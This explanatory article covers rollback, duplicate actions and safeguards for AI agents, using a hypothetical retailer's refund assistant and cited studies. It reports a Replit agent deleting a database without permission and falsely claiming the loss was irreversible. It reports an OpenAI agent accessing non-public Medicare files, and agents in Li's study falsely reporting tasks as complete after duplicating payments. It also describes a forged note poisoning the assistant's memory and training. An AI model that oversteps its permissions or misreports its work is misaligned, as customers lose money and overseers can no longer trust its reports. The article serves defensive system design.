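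Compensation can cause harm of its own. The assistant could offset a wrong refund by charging the customer again, but if the list includes someone who did return the kettle, charging them would be a new mistake. The retailer should therefore require separate approval for each charge. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, likewise treats compensation as a new operation that needs its own permission and audit record.

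Changing the password makes the forger's copy useless. If the snapshot contains the old password, the retailer also has to update the assistant's saved credentials after the rollback. The retailer can't change its customers' names and addresses, and deleting its own copies of the list would not affect the forger's copy. The most useful thing it can do is warn the customers quickly.

### Two real cases

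In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a database without permission, an incident that Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, described in posts on X. The agent told Lemkin that the deletion could not be reversed, but according to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, saved checkpoints later allowed the company to reverse it. Replit's spokesperson said that the agent had made this claim up, and that the company now has it search Replit's documentation to give more accurate information. An operator should therefore check the backups directly rather than rely on the agent's account.

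In June 2026, an OpenAI agent reportedly accessed non-public files from Medicare, the US public health-insurance programme mainly for older people. Restoring an earlier version of the model would not reverse the access or recover any copies of the files. Investigators would have to establish which files the agent opened, where their contents went and whether the agent still has access.

No one has shown that continual learning caused either incident, but the same limits on recovery would apply if a harmful update had caused it.

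### Why a restored assistant may pay twice

A rollback can also cause new harm by removing the record of a correct action. Suppose a customer returned an ordinary kettle on day 30 and the assistant rightly paid her $40. The memory restored from $A_{10}$ doesn't include the payment. If she writes again to ask when the money will arrive, the assistant may send another $40.

Payment services often protect against duplicate payments with an *idempotency key*, a unique reference attached to each request. If the service receives the same key twice, it returns the first result instead of paying again. This works only if the caller reuses the key when retrying a request.

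A restored agent may repeat an action it has already taken. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, a coding agent, with the Qwen3-32B model and a simulated bank. When the researchers restored the agent to a point before a transfer it had already made, it repeated the transfer in all ten trials, because it generated a new reference each time and the bank treated the request as new. In ten runs without a restore, it made no duplicate transfers. With only ten trials, the 95% lower bound on the repetition rate is 74%. None of the 12 agent frameworks the researchers surveyed guarantees that an outside action happens only once.

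The retailer's payment software could create the key from the number of the return in the retailer's accounts, which a rollback doesn't change. Building the key from the content of the request would be less reliable, as Trofimov and Novikov found in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026), which examined recorded runs of agents in simulated applications. In 143 cases, the agent's code failed partway through, after changing something outside the agent, and the agent carried on. It did harm in 30 of these cases, an estimated rate of 24.6% after adjusting for how the researchers drew the sample. In all 30, the harm was still there at the end of the run.

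Twenty of the 30 harmful cases involved duplicates. In the other ten, the agent deleted data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. A key based on the content of each request would have matched every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30, but it would also have matched actions that the task required in 30 cases. The retailer would have this problem if a customer returned two identical kettles, because the second refund would look like a copy of the first. Almost all the confirmed cases came from one simulated shopping application, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

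The retailer also can't find all the harm by searching its logs for repeated requests. In a wider set of cases from the same study, a rule that looked for repeated requests found 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all harmful recoveries.

A rollback can also restore used approvals. Suppose a manager gives the assistant a single-use approval for one large refund, and the assistant uses it. A snapshot from just before the payment still contains the approval. Zheng and colleagues found that a service accepted a used approval in both of their trials when it checked only the signature. When the service kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected them all. The retailer should keep that list outside the assistant's snapshots.

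### When nobody knows whether the action happened

The retailer may not know whether the money went out if it stops the assistant in the middle of a payment. The payment service may never have received the request, may still be processing it, or may have paid and sent a reply that didn't arrive. *Agent libOS* stresses that a missing reply is never evidence that nothing happened.

Checking the account before trying again doesn't fully solve this. Li proves it by comparing two situations. In one, the original request never takes effect, so the assistant has to send another to complete the task. In the other, the original takes effect after a long delay. Until then, every check gives the same result in both, so an assistant that sends a new request in the first situation will also send one in the second, where the customer then gets two refunds.

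Waiting is safe only if the operator knows the longest possible delay. In one of Li's simulations, delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The share of requests that would still be outstanding after an hour is

$$\frac{\ln(7{,}200/3{,}600)}{\ln(7{,}200/40)} \approx 0.13,$$

so an operator who waited an hour before retrying would still risk a duplicate in 13% of such cases.

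Li tested nine models in 25,930 simulated episodes. The strongest models, instructed to act exactly once, duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes when it had taken effect and only the reply was missing, and in 56% when the original request was still in progress. Offering idempotency keys for every action reduced the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so the retailer should check the payment records as well as the assistant's report.

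Preventing duplicate payments doesn't reveal whether the first one went through. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, simulated crashes that came after an outside action but before the agent's software had recorded it. When the software had duplicate protection but didn't later check with the outside service, there were no duplicates, but all 100 outcomes remained unresolved. The full system made that check and resolved such cases, but its throughput was only about a seventh of the least protected version's.

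AID-Guard, a system by Tong, Dai and Guo (2026), in *AID-Guard*, treats an unknown outcome as a reason to withhold further permission. For a refund, it would work like this:

1. The system reserves one use of the approval for the exact refund that someone approved.
2. If the reply is lost, the reservation stays in place, and the assistant can't get permission for a replacement payment.
3. The system asks the payment provider for the final result.
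4. If the provider confirms the payment, the case is closed. If the provider confirms that no payment took place, it must also block the original request from taking effect later. The system can then cancel the reservation or allow exactly one replacement.

The block prevents the late payment in Li's second situation. It works only if the provider can permanently cancel a request, report its final status and keep that status long enough. With other providers, AID-Guard leaves the outcome unresolved until an operator or a separate check with the provider settles it.

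Tong and colleagues tested AID-Guard, along with the provider features it needs, in the test mode of the payment company Stripe, where no real money moves. All 210 trials in the main set ended as expected. In 30 more, they tried to confirm and cancel a payment at the same moment. The cancellation took effect first every time, so these trials don't show what happens when the confirmation takes effect just before the cancellation.

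AID-Guard raised the median time for an action from 2.9 to 6.8 seconds, and recovering from a lost reply took about 10 seconds. Under the strictest permission rules, an agent using a DeepSeek model completed 20 of 48 harmless tasks, compared with 41 without AID-Guard. Looser rules let agents complete more tasks in a separate run, again without any unsafe actions.

If the retailer used AID-Guard, it would have to exclude the store of reservations from the assistant's rollback, because an old copy could show a used approval as unused. An old copy can look consistent on its own, and the prototype has no independent witness that could reveal the entries missing from it.

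### How a false rule returns from outside

The 200 emails can also undo the repair. Once the assistant has published the false rule, the rule is part of the environment that supplies its next training data:

$$A_t \rightarrow \text{email} \rightarrow \mathcal{E}_{t+1} \rightarrow d_{t+1} \rightarrow A_{t+2}.$$

If each recipient has a 1% chance per week of writing to the retailer about the rule, the chance that at least one writes in the first week is $1-0.99^{200}$, or 87%. The repaired assistant would then read a customer's message quoting what appears to be the retailer's own policy. It might save the rule as a new memory, and the nightly training might include the conversation.

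The rule may look better supported than it did the first time. Suppose the assistant had also put it on a public help page and a shopping site had copied it from there. Quarantine could then count a customer's message, the help page and the shopping site as three separate sources for the rule. All three come from the forged note, but the retailer's provenance record would not show this because it ends where the information left the retailer's systems.

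Before resuming the nightly updates, the retailer should check its log of what the assistant has sent out, then correct the help page, write to the 200 customers and ask the shopping site to change its copy.

Blocking every mention of the false rule would also block the fact that the retailer sent it to 200 people, which the assistant needs to know to answer them properly. It is probably safest to pass their conversations to an employee and keep those conversations out of the training data. This example shows how a false rule could return, but not how often that happens.

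### Delayed execution, approval and undo tools

The retailer could have limited the damage by delaying the assistant's actions, asking a person to approve them or preparing a way to undo them. The table shows how each method would apply to the wrong refunds, assuming one request about a travel kettle every ten days, as before, and 100 refund requests of all kinds per day.

| Method | Wrong refunds prevented by day 64 | Cost |
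|---|---|---|
| Holding each refund for three days | About 0.3 of 5.4 | Every customer waits three more days |
| A three-minute check of each refund | Possibly all | Five hours of staff time a day |
| Undo tools | None | Storage and slower software |

A hold can stop only the refunds that are still waiting when someone discovers the fault. This fault went undetected for 54 days, so a three-day hold would have stopped few of them. Delays work better when the system uses the time to check the action. *Cordon* (2026) proposes holding an agent's outside actions until the whole task passes its checks and the operator can still restore the local data. If a check fails, the agent discards the waiting actions. Once the actions are released, the operator can only compensate for them and audit them.

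Even a short delay could have been enough to stop the email to the 200 owners, since an employee might have noticed a new refund rule in a mass mailing. A delay could also have given someone time to stop the message containing the password.

Approval depends on what the reviewer can see. An employee who sees only "refund allowed under supplier terms" would probably approve the payment. If the screen also showed that the rule came from one unverified note, the employee would have a reason to check the rule. IT Brew describes a simpler case, in which a consultant added a confirmation step to a scheduling agent that could book a meeting with the wrong person. The client had wanted a fast agent but accepted the extra step to avoid such errors.

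Undo tools are good at restoring data that the operator controls. In August 2025, the security company Rubrik released a "rewind" function that can restore files, databases, settings and code that an agent has changed. One of its managers told IT Brew that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's control are harder to undo. IT Brew also describes a preventive measure in which a fixed script performs the critical task and writes an "undo file" with the original state or the exact steps needed to restore it. More detailed recovery slows the system while it runs. ANCORA increased response times by up to 19.8% and cut requests handled per second by up to 17.8%.

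The protection should suit the type of action. The assistant could edit product files freely if the retailer keeps every version. For refunds, a daily spending limit caps the total loss at that limit multiplied by the number of days the fault goes unnoticed, so $200 a day over 54 days would allow at most $10,800. The harm from a disclosed password or address has no such cap, so an employee should approve any message that sends customer data outside the company, and the payment and order software should hold the passwords so the assistant never sees them.
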